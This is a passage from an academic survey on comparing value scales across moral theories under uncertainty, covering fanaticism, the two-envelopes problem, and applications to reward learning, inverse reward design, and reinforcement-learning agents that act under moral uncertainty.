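The numbers give no reason to prefer one pair to another. A reason would have to come from what U and V measure.

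### Average and total utilitarianism

Even when we know exactly what two theories measure, there may be no good anchor. Average and total utilitarianism both value only happiness, but total utilitarianism determines almost every decision if the agent matches the two on one-person worlds, and average utilitarianism does if the agent matches them on worlds with enormous populations.

MacAskill and colleagues quote a numerical example of this from Brian Hedden. An agent can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so will halve average happiness. If the average starts at 1, it falls by 0.5, while total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion. If the agent scales the two views to agree on one-person worlds, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. The agent should then increase the population unless its credence in the total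 view is below about one in 12 billion.

Suppose the agent instead matches the views on worlds with N people. Making everyone one point happier raises the average by 1 and the total by N, so a point of total happiness is worth 1/N of a point of average happiness:

| People in the matching world | Gain on the total view | Loss on the average view | Credence in the total view needed |
|---|---|---|---|
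| 1 | 6 billion | 0.5 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 12 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.5 | Within about 10⁻⁹⁰ of certainty |

Matching at 12 billion looks fair only because of the numbers in this choice. If the population instead rose to 13 billion, again with half the average happiness, the loss on the average view would be 12 times the gain on the total view. If it rose to 10¹⁵, the gain would be more than 80,000 times the loss. Hedden concludes that, whatever the unit, the average view swamps the total view for smaller increases in population and is swamped by it for larger ones.

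On the total view, the value of one person's happiness doesn't depend on how many other people there are, while on the average view it shrinks as that number grows. So even the value of one person's enjoyable cup of tea can be the same on both views at only one population size, and it is hard to see how to choose that size without being arbitrary.

### A lie that would save ten lives

A shared unit can also seem right and still lead to a verdict that is hard to accept. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which each life saved is worth 1 and the lie costs 0.01. But he has a credence of 0.0001%, or one in a million, in a near-absolutist view. On this view a life saved is also worth 1, but a lie is as bad as 100 million deaths. The expected value of lying, compared with doing nothing, is

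0.999999 × 9.99 + 0.000001 × (10 − 100,000,000) ≈ −90.

Doug must let the ten people die. The near-absolutist view decides the case at any credence above about one in ten million. This is fanaticism, which bargaining partly avoided by ignoring the size of a theory's units. (In MacAskill and colleagues' own version of the case, Doug has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong.)

One response is to accept the verdict, on the ground that an agent should not play down stakes just because they are inconvenient. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did extensive calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated the expected value of the test. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this was no reason to think the planet's destruction would be less bad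 if Teller was right, and they argue that high stakes on a moral theory should be treated the same way. Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. According to *In Defence of Fanaticism*, anyone who rejects fanaticism under ordinary uncertainty must give up either the transitivity of "morally better than" or a weak principle about trade-offs.

The analogy with Teller works only if the agent already has a common unit. The destruction of the planet is equally bad whether or not Teller was right, so a single scale covers both hypotheses. For Doug, the common unit is the shared value of a life. But whether more is at stake on total utilitarianism than on average utilitarianism depends on the anchor, so the stakes cannot determine which anchor to use.

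Another response is to anchor the two views on the lie, which is bad on both views, instead of on lives. The lie then has a value of −0.01 on each view, and saving a life is worth only a ten-billionth of a point on the near-absolutist view. With these weights, Doug should lie.

MacAskill and colleagues find the match on lives more plausible but are not certain of it, so they suggest that Doug divide his credence between the two. In effect, he then has credence in two versions of utilitarianism, one of which has a scale ten billion times as large as the other's. He should lie if his credence in the larger version is at least 1/999 of his credence in near-absolutism. (They give 1/99, for a lie that does ten times as much harm.)

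This gives the verdict most people want, but for a poor reason, since a version of utilitarianism with a credence of about one in a billion now decides the case. If someone added an equally improbable version of near-absolutism with a still larger scale, Doug would have to tell the truth again.

Infinite stakes make things worse. Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that an agent should either accept fanatical verdicts or have no more than an infinitesimal credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that with a credence of zero, no evidence could ever change Doug's mind. They add that he can't just accept the verdict either, because he should also give some credence to a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong, which makes the expected value of each option undefined. They regard this as an unsolved problem for decision theory in general,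 and suggest that treating absolutism as only a ranking and using the Borda rule might avoid it.

### The two-envelopes problem

Doug's anchors give different verdicts because his two views disagree about how a lie compares with a life. The same conflict arises whenever an agent is unsure of the ratio between two goods. Suppose there are even odds that X is worth 10 Y or 0.1 Y. If the agent fixes the value of Y at 1, the average value of X is

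0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

If it instead fixes the value of X at 1, Y is worth either 0.1 or 10, and the average is again 5.05. Each good now seems to be worth about five times as much as the other.

This resembles a well-known puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. A naive calculation implies that the owner of either envelope should swap it for the other. *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* gives a moral version, in which someone can help either two elephants or one human. There is a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that brain size matters, in which case each elephant counts a quarter as much as the human. Whichever side's value is held fixed, helping the other side is 5/4 as good in expectation, so someone who plans to help either side will calculate that they should help the other.

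Writing out the values of X and Y shows what has gone wrong:

| Unit held fixed | View 1: X, Y | View 2: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 10, 1 | 0.1, 1 |
| X | 1, 0.1 | 1, 10 |

The lower row divides View 1's numbers from the upper row by ten and multiplies View 2's by ten. Neither view's preferences change, but View 2's weight relative to View 1's grows a hundredfold. So the two averages of 5.05 come from two different choices of scale. An agent cannot derive the scales from an expectation across value functions, because it needs the scales to calculate the expectation. If X and Y were sums of money, the agent could count both in dollars, and the ratio between them would pose no problem.

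Sometimes one value can serve as a fixed unit, as the dollar does. Suppose someone knows from experience how bad human pain is, but is unsure how much chickens feel. It makes sense to hold the value of human pain fixed, because the uncertainty is about chickens. This makes less sense if the person is unsure whether pain matters more than unfulfilled wishes, since they then have no reason to hold either value fixed.

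Another remedy is to take the geometric mean of the ratios. If the ratio is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, the geometric mean is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, whichever good supplies the unit. But if X is worthless on some view, even a tiny credence in that view makes the geometric mean zero. The agent can also drop the shared unit and use a normalization or a parliament. If doing nothing is worth 0 on both views, range normalization makes X and Y tie.

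### The skeptics

The philosophers Hudson, Gracely and Broome doubt that there is a right unit to find. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Hudson and Gracely hold that differences in value are never comparable across moral theories, and Broome holds that they almost never are. The most general argument for this view is that a theory's ranking of lotteries does not fix its unit. If a theory is nothing more than this ranking, it is meaningless to say that one theory's unit is larger than another's. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a case that favors the skeptics. On one theory only happiness has value, and on the other only the cultivation of virtue does, so neither theory contains an exchange rate between the two.

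However, the argument as it stands also rules out the comparison between utilitarians who count animals and those who don't, even though that comparison seems clear enough. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories can differ in why things are good even when they give the same ranking. For example, someone who gives extra value to the welfare of friends might come to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. This person could decide either that friendship adds no value or that everyone's welfare has the extra value that friends' welfare had. Both conclusions lead to the same ranking, but strangers matter more on the second, so more is at stake in decisions about them.

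Tarsney argues that a few good comparisons are enough to answer the general objection, even if many theories remain incomparable. This seems right, and it allows for limited skepticism. Someone who is sure that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable even if both were good can reasonably treat the pleasure-only and achievement-only theories as incomparable too.

MacAskill and colleagues also propose an account of what makes comparisons true. On their view, an option has a certain amount of value, just as an object has a certain mass. One theory could differ from another only in that every difference in value was twice as large, as a world could differ from ours only in that everything was twice as massive. Every rescaling of a value function is then a separate theory, and the agent divides its credence among them.

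This turns the choice of scale into a question about credences without making it much easier. MacAskill and colleagues mention a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. They rightly find this version implausible, but suppose an agent puts 0.01% of its credence in prioritarianism on it and the rest on a version where the year is worth the same as on utilitarianism. The average scale is then about 101, and almost all of that comes from the version the agent finds less plausible.

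### Reasoning back from cases

Jacob Ross suggested starting from judgments about what to do. Suppose Kate has 80% credence in commonsense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has a strong duty to give much of it to the very poor. If she judges that she should donate, the difference in value between donating and not donating must be at least four times as large on Singer's view as on the commonsense view.

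MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. They say Kate judges that she should donate because she already thinks more is at stake on Singer's view. Tarsney adds that such judgments may be unreliable, and that even reliable ones would not explain why the comparison holds.

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, accepts the order that these critics reject. On this account, there are no comparisons apart from facts about uncertain agents. A comparison is the result of ideal deliberation, guided by certain epistemic norms, about what to do under uncertainty. By Riedener's theorems, described earlier, if the resulting preferences under uncertainty meet Harsanyi-type conditions, they reveal the weights. The account does not need amounts of value to exist as masses do, which Riedener counts as an advantage. Broome seems to have found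 this direction attractive too, since MacAskill and colleagues report that in 2013 he endorsed the idea that facts about what to do determine the comparisons.

Whether constructivism can guide an agent depends on how much the agent has already settled. If it already knows how to rank every lottery at its actual credences, the theorem only describes that ranking. But if it has firm judgments about some cases and none about others, the theorem can carry them over. Suppose the agent is sure that it should choose A over D even if its credence in V were 98%. A is better by 10 on U, and D is better by 2 on V. If a point of V is worth r points of U, the judgment requires

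0.02 × 10 ≥ 0.98 × 2 × r,

so r is at most about 0.102. That is below the tipping point of 0.1125, so with equal credences the agent should choose A over C. A judgment about a lopsided case has settled a close one. It has to be a very exact judgment, though. If the agent were sure of A over D only up to a credence of 95% in V, r could be as high as 0.26, and the choice between A and C would remain open.

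The rest of the guidance has to come from the norms of deliberation. One such norm is Conservatism, which Riedener suggests might be justified if people have some fallible ability to detect moral facts, since they would then have reason to revise their moral beliefs as little as possible. Conservatism would rule out the millionfold version of prioritarianism for someone who started out as a utilitarian.

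But minimal revision doesn't always give a single answer. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Thomas first believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare, and then that the two are equally valuable. He could raise the value of animal welfare tenfold or cut the value of human welfare to a tenth. Either change would preserve his old belief about the other value, as in the two-envelopes problem. His reason for changing his mind can decide between them. He should raise the value of animal welfare if he came to think that animals are rational in the relevant sense, and lower the value of human welfare if he came to think that rationality adds no value.

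### Avoiding comparisons

Jennifer Carr has tried to avoid comparing theories altogether. On her proposal, an agent does not divide its credence among moral theories. It divides it among hypotheses about how valuable each option really is, by whatever value function is in fact correct. The expected value of an option a is then

Σ cr(u(a) = λ) · λ,

where u is the correct value function and cr(u(a) = λ) is the agent's credence that a is worth λ. No theory appears in the formula, so there seems to be nothing to compare.

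Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the numbers λ must still share a unit, and that the agent needs a reason to think they do. Someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat fish might find one value function on Peter Singer's blog and another in an old manuscript by W. D. Ross. Calling them both hypotheses about the correct value function doesn't establish how a unit of value in one compares with a unit in the other.

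Aboodi thinks the proposal can work when an agent builds all the hypotheses herself. In one example, Inti has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering matters much compared with human concerns. On the first hypothesis, it doesn't, and she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. On the second, animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and she assigns values in the same unit. Going without the fish would be just as frustrating, so avoiding it stays at −1, but eating it falls to −6. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish. This result is fairly robust, and would change only if a point on the second hypothesis were worth less than 0.4 of a point on the first.

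Inti can keep the unit constant because both hypotheses are hers and she knows what each number stands for. The agent that receives U and V as two columns of numbers is more like the reader of the blog and the manuscript. If it knew what the columns measured, it might find a shared difference. Until then, it has no evidence about whether a point of V is worth more or less than 0.1125 points of U.

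## Posterior probabilities as weights in agents that learn their reward

An agent that doesn't know what U and V measure can still learn from what people do. In *Bayesian reward learning*, the agent starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each reward function that might capture what people want. It also needs a model of behavior, which gives the probability of each act a person might choose if a given reward function were the right one. The agent then updates on what it sees by Bayes' rule,

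P(u | data) ∝ P(data | u) · P(u),

and the result is its *posterior*. The posterior supplies the credences, but the scales come from the prior and the model of behavior, often without anyone having chosen them deliberately.

The usual model is the noisy one that Gölz and colleagues used for pairs of answers, extended to any number of options. A person picks option x with probability proportional to exp(β · u(x)), so a larger β again means more reliable choices. Suppose the agent starts with equal credence in U and V, sets β to 1, and writes V with its numbers divided by ten. It then sees someone pick A over B. A is 1 point better than B on U and half a point worse on V, so this choice has a probability of 73% if U is right and 38% if V is right. The agent's credence in U rises from 50% to 66%.

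With V's original numbers, B is better than A by 5 points on V, so a person who judges by V would choose A with a probability of only 0.7%. The same choice then raises the agent's credence in U to 99%. Dividing V by ten keeps the preferences V represents but changes the predicted choices of a person who judges by V. The scale of a function therefore affects both parts of its weight, because it also affects how fast the agent's credence changes.

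### The posterior mean

Suppose the agent has seen all the evidence it will ever get and must choose a lottery L. Its expected reward is the sum, over reward functions, of each one's posterior probability times the expected reward of L on that function:

Σᵢ P(uᵢ | data) · Σₓ L(x) · uᵢ(x) = Σₓ L(x) · [ Σᵢ P(uᵢ | data) · uᵢ(x) ].

The right side swaps the order of the two sums. The expression in square brackets is the *posterior mean reward* of outcome x, and nothing else about the posterior affects the choice. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with posterior probabilities as the credences and each function on whatever scale it was written in.

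The condition that the agent can learn nothing more matters. With equal credences and V's numbers divided by ten, A has the highest posterior mean, at 6 points. If the agent could first find out which function is right, it would choose A if that was U and C if it was V, and get 10 points either way. Finding out first is therefore worth up to 4 points, a gain that an agent would miss if it only maximized its current mean.

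### Scales hidden in the prior

A prior over reward functions usually includes only one scaling of each function, because otherwise it would have to divide its probability among infinitely many multiples of the same function. The rule for choosing that scaling is a normalization.

One common-sense rule is to limit rewards to between 0 and 1. If the limit applies to complete outcomes and every function reaches both ends, this is range normalization. But designers of learning agents often define reward for each step, and functions with the same limit per step can have very different ranges over complete outcomes. Suppose one function gives 1 for every step spent in the sun and another gives 1 only for the step on which a parcel arrives. Over a hundred steps, the first can total 100 and the second only 1, so a prior that treats them alike at each step gives the first a hundred times the range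 of the second.

For rewards of the form w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists measurable features of x and w gives the value of each, the designer can also require every w to have length 1. If the features are uncorrelated across the options and each has variance σ², the variance of w · φ is σ² times the squared length of w, so unit length gives every function the same variance. In general, though, the functions' relative scales depend on the units of the features. If the designer switches a distance feature from meters to kilometers, a function that depends only on distance gives a kilometer the value it used to give a meter, so its scale falls by a factor of a thousand relative to functions that don't depend on distance.

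### Scale or reliability?

In the noisy-choice model, the agent cannot learn the scales from choice data alone, because β and u appear only as the product β · u(x). Doubling a person's reward differences and halving their reliability leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The agent's conclusion about either β or the scale of u therefore depends on its assumption about the other.

In the simplest approach, the designer fixes β at 1 and lets the agent learn the size of the rewards. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 95% of the time and a safe treatment over a fast one 73% of the time. The fitted reward differences are ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 for the drinks and ln(73/27) ≈ 1.0 for the treatments, so the agent treats the choice of drink as about three times as important. But the person may simply know which drink they like and find medical choices confusing.

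In this case the agent could ask whether the person would accept the worse drink to get the better treatment, because one value function covers both. It can't do the same for rival value functions, because a person who judges by V never reveals how a point of V compares with a point of U.

The confusion can change the agent's decision. Suppose its prior includes V both with the original numbers and with those numbers divided by ten. If someone who judges by V picks B over A 99% of the time, the evidence favors the original numbers, but if they do so 62% of the time, it favors the smaller ones. Over a wide range of credences, as before, the agent chooses C with the original numbers and A with the smaller ones. It would therefore give V more weight because the person who held it was more consistent, which has no obvious bearing on how much is at stake if V is right.

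### Treating a written reward as evidence

People can also reveal their values by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava, so her reward function, the *proxy*, has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the proxy literally may later drive through lava.

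Their model assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true list of weights on the features, the probability of a proxy is proportional to

exp(β · w · φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's path when it follows that proxy on the training map. As before, β and the length of w appear only as a product, so the robot can't tell a careful designer from one with a lot at stake. (One of the paper's approximations treats the proxy as β demonstrations of good behavior. This separates the two, but only by assuming how noisily the imagined demonstrator acts.)

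Because the training map has no lava, every possible weight on lava predicts the proxy equally well, so the robot's posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the mean discards the uncertainty they had computed. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which infers one reward from several proxies written for different environments, plans with the mean but notes that risk-averse planning is an alternative.

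### Constants in worst-case planning

In the 2017 paper's risk-averse method, the robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and picks the path whose lowest reward on any of them is highest. Under this method, adding a constant to one function can change the choice, though it never changes which option has the highest weighted sum. With the original numbers for U and V, A has the highest minimum, at 10 points. Adding 15 to every entry in U's column gives B the highest minimum, at 24, and adding 50 instead gives C the highest, at 51.

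Rewards therefore need a reference point. The robot can choose a reference option, subtract its value from every option's value on each function, and compare the worst gains. In the example, this gives:

| Reference | Worst gain of A | Worst gain of B | Worst gain of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −9 | A |
| B | −5 | 0 | −8 | B |
| C | −80 | −75 | 0 | C |
| D | −2 | 3 | 1 | B |
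| Average of all five | −13.4 | −8.4 | −3.4 | C |

When A, B or C is the reference, it wins, because every alternative is worse on at least one function. The reference is much like the disagreement point in bargaining, and it has just as much influence. Using a reference also doesn't remove the problem of scale. With D as the reference, dividing V's numbers by ten changes the choice from B to C.

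Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first was the robot's starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The second was the average features of the path the proxy produced in training, which makes the robot try to reproduce familiar behavior. The third was a measure of how much reward was available across all possible paths, calculated separately for each function. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for a familiar kind of path to exist. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

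They also compared taking the worst case once for a whole path with taking it separately at each step. The stepwise method is more cautious, since a different reward function can be the worst at each step, and it proved much more robust. They explain that the robot has only a limited sample from its posterior, and the whole-path method needs a single sampled function to be pessimistic about every dangerous kind of terrain at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this work, lists the same options: a worst case for each state or path, or a comparison with baseline features.

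The main experiments used simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In one simple condition, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. In the other, it had two sets of sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava. In two harder conditions, it saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell, and no feature identified lava.

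Robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. The advantage was clear in the simple conditions and when Alice's proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when her proxy relied on a classifier trained to recognize only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

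The experiments show that the posterior contained useful information that the mean would have lost, but not that planning for the worst case is a good general rule for combining value functions. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The robot also violates independence, like the cautious agent in Riedener's example.

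### Trolley problems for learning agents

Inverse reward design assumes that the evidence is about one true reward function. In other work, the designer supplies several moral theories and the agent has to act on all of them. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing tendency to treat moral good and evil as additional goals, which researchers either express in a separate reward or combine with other goals into a single reward, which requires weights.

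An early attempt to choose such weights by a rule came from Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch, which sends it towards one bystander instead. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes:

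| Theory | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 |
| Deontological, rescaled | −10 | 0 |

The last two rows represent the same preferences. With five people on the track, an agent that weights the rewards by credence and adds them flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20% with the first of these rows, or above about 71% with the second. Because of this dependence on scale, Ecoffet and Lehman look for rules that give the theories equal influence.

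Their first rule is *Nash voting*, named after the Nash equilibrium and unrelated to Nash's bargaining solution. Each theory has its own neural network, which can vote for or against any action at any step. Every network has the same budget of votes for the whole episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. Training makes the networks compete, each to maximize value according to its own theory.

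The second is *variance voting*, which divides each theory's values by their standard deviation. An action's value here depends on what the agent does afterwards, so Ecoffet and Lehman train each theory's value estimates on what the combined agent actually does. This avoids the "illusion of control", the natural mistake of computing a theory's values as if that theory would control all later choices. Suppose the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a large man in front of the trolley. With this mistake, the lie's value would be too high under a theory that favors pushing him, even if the other theory's vote were certain to block the push.

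They compared the rules on four problems:

| Problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One switch decision | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Flips the switch more readily as X rises |
| Two in a row, the second with unknown X | The first decision depends somewhat on X | Not compared |
| A compromise is available | Almost never chooses it | Chooses it when credences are similar |
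| A "doomsday" action is added | Choices stay the same | Often stops flipping the switch |

The failures of Nash voting come from tactical voting. A theory has a reason to save votes when a second decision may have higher stakes, but with only one decision to make, it spends its whole budget even if little is at stake for it.

Similarly, compromising brings no benefit to a theory with the higher credence. In the third problem, the agent can push one man, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. These options are worth −1, −2 and −X on the utilitarian theory, where X is the number of people on the track, and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. When X is ten, a weighted sum chooses the diversion if a deontological point has between a third and eight times the weight of a utilitarian point. Variance voting can therefore choose the diversion, whereas no weights make B win in the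 running example. Nash voting chose the diversion only when each network had trained without information about which theory it would face, which made tactical voting harder.

Nash voting was also hard to train to a stable result. A theory might also create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes, though the paper did not test this possible weakness.

Variance voting responds to stakes only because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, which makes the normalization broad. If they recomputed the variance for a single choice between two actions, the method would reduce to majority voting. Even the broad version is sensitive to actions that no theory would choose. The doomsday action is worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Suppose the agent faces just one decision, with five people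 on the track. If doomsday isn't an option, variance voting flips the switch when the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to about 89%, because it accounts for most of the utilitarian theory's variance. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the agent could detect and remove this action, but they don't know how to do the same in less obvious cases.

They also considered having credence set a theory's budget instead of multiplying its votes. If the number of votes a theory can cast is the square root of its budget, as in some voting systems, the result depends on how the agent counts theories. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, flipping the switch wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, doing nothing wins by 0.89 to 0.77.

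Choosing a theory at random also works badly when an agent makes a new choice at every step. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favors shutting down the internet forever. If the agent picks each theory with probability equal to its credence, it is more likely than not to shut down the internet within 700 decisions.

These experiments illustrate the rules well, but they are weak evidence about how the rules would perform elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the rewards by hand and trained each variant once. They also set the credences themselves, so the agents learned how to act on their moral uncertainty but not which theory was more likely.

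### Credences that depend on the action

More recent work adjusts the credences to the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot should trust a theory less when it can't apply the theory reliably. Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital during a blockade. The robot has time to save only one of two rooms. The room on the left contains insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot's predictions about the insulin are poor because it has little time and computing power.

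In their framework, every pair of a theory and an action gets a reliability score between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies its credence in the theory by this score and rescales the results so they add up to 1 for each action. Suppose the robot starts with 60% credence in a utilitarian theory and 40% in a deontological one. If the utilitarian theory has a reliability of 0.1 for the left room and every other score is 1, the robot's credence in the utilitarian theory falls to about 13% for the left room and stays at 60% for the right room.

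This procedure can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil show this with act utilitarianism, which calculates consequences case by case, and a two-level version, which follows rules where it has them. Both prefer the left room, but the two-level theory has a reliable rule for the right room:

| Theory | Left: value | Left: credence | Right: value | Right: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
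| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a wide class of rules that adjust credences by action, including maximizing expected value. They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people.

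The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify going right. The robot goes right only because the two-level theory assigns high values to both rooms and gets more weight if the robot goes right. Subtracting 3 from both values leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot would go left. Adding a constant to a theory's values can change the choice here, as it can in worst-case planning, because the credences are no longer the same for every option.

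It is simpler to represent the robot's doubts about the blockade in the probabilities it gives to outcomes, because they are doubts about what will happen if it saves the insulin. The same theory of what is good can't be 60% likely to be right about one room and 13% likely to be right about the other. If the robot keeps its credences in the theories fixed and lowers its estimate of how many people the insulin will save, it may still reject the left room, but only if that room is worse on at least one theory.

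### News about the size of the universe

An agent that keeps learning also has to decide when to set the scales of its value functions. Suppose it has credence in total utilitarianism and in a local view on which only people nearby matter. It thinks there is a 99% chance that the universe can support one unit of future life and a 1% chance that it can support 1,000. It can secure either all of that potential, which matters on the total view, or everything of value on the local view, but not both.

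The expected amount at stake on the total view is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 10.99 units. Suppose the agent now sets the scales so that this counts as much as what is at stake on the local view, and then learns the true size:

| News | Stakes on the total view, relative to the local view | Credence the total view needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Small universe | 0.09 | 92% |
| Large universe | 91 | 1.1% |

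Unless the agent's credences are very unequal, it will devote all its effort to one of the views, and what it learns determines which. This seems wrong if the aim was to give the two views equal influence. The agent could avoid this by resetting the scales after it learns the size of the universe, so that the two views have equal stakes in either case. It would then follow the view with more credence, regardless of the universe's size.

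But resetting is a worse plan from the agent's own earlier standpoint. Suppose the credences are equal, so that the reset scales produce a tie and the agent tosses a coin. Before the news, the agent's expected value on each view is half the maximum possible. If the agent instead keeps its original scales, it will follow the total view in a large universe and the local view in a small one. Its expected value is then 91% of the maximum on the total view and 99% on the local view. Keeping the original scales is better on both views, so an agent that knows it will reset them has a reason to prevent itself from doing so.

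Seen this way, giving all the effort to one view is the result of a good trade. Delegates in a moral parliament would agree to it if they could bargain before learning the size of the universe. The total view's delegate would give up control in the small universe, where little is at stake for that view, in return for control in the large one. Afterwards, the trade would look bad only to the delegate whose view lost, much as insurance looks like a waste of money to someone whose house didn't burn down.

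A harder problem is that the terms depend on what the agent believed when it set the scales. If it had given the large universe a one-in-a-million chance, the expected stakes on the total view would have been about 1 unit, and learning that the universe was large would have made that view count about 1,000 times as much as the local one. If it had given some probability to a universe that can support unlimited life, the expected stakes would have been infinite, and the total view would have had no influence in any finite universe.

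The date on which the agent sets its scales can matter just as much. Suppose that, on one value function, today's act determines almost all the value, and later acts can change it by at most one part in ten billion. If the agent sets its scales today, it will almost ignore that function from tomorrow on, but if it waits until tomorrow, it will treat those tiny differences as the function's whole range. The agent could instead set its scales as if it had no evidence yet, but someone would still have to decide what it believed at that point.

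Another repair could be to set a separate scale in advance for each possible size of the universe. This makes the stakes equal in both universes without waiting to learn which size is correct. But a unit of life in the large universe then counts for a thousandth of what it counts for in the small one, so this replaces total utilitarianism with something closer to average utilitarianism.

The scales can be reset even when the agent learns nothing new about the world. In variance voting, a theory's variance depends on which situations the agent gets into. Those depend on its actions, which depend on its credences. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore train a model to predict the variance for each set of credences. This lets a designer change the credences without retraining the agent, but changing them also changes the scales. If an agent updated its own credences, evidence about which theory is right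 would affect its decisions twice, through the credences and through the scales. A Bayesian agent with fixed scales avoids this because evidence changes only the probabilities.

### Weights that follow correct predictions

The weights should change with evidence unrelated to values in one setting, when an agent acts for several people who have different beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

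If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy before they see the cake.

No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob everything. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if it is above two thirds, the robot gives Alice everything. The color makes no difference in any of these cases. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and the robot could break the tie by color, but then either Alice or Bob would expect at most 20.

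The solution is to multiply each person's weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal, a red cake makes their ratio 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favor. She then has 90% of the total weight, well above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal, with each person judging it by their own beliefs, exactly when it follows this rule at every step for some starting weights. If everyone has the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all the weights by the same number, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

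In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested an agent of this kind on a small grid with two goals. The first person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted goal 2 and believed that each move fails with a probability of 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. By then, the second person's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight dropped to zero permanently.

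Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing person would expect at each point by running 100 simulations under that person's beliefs. The second person kept expecting a good result until the agent turned, and then their expectations fell sharply. The first person's expectations collapsed after the first failed move. Either might then want to end the arrangement, although both had reason to accept it at the start.

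The formula is the same as for a Bayesian agent's posterior, and as Desai and colleagues observe, the agent behaves as if it were learning whose utility function is correct. It isn't learning this, because Alice's correct guess about the cake's color is no evidence that she deserves the cake more than Bob does. The weights shift because Alice and Bob agreed to a bet. Brandl's version of the Pareto condition ignores agreements that rest on incompatible beliefs, so it would not require the robot to honor the bet.

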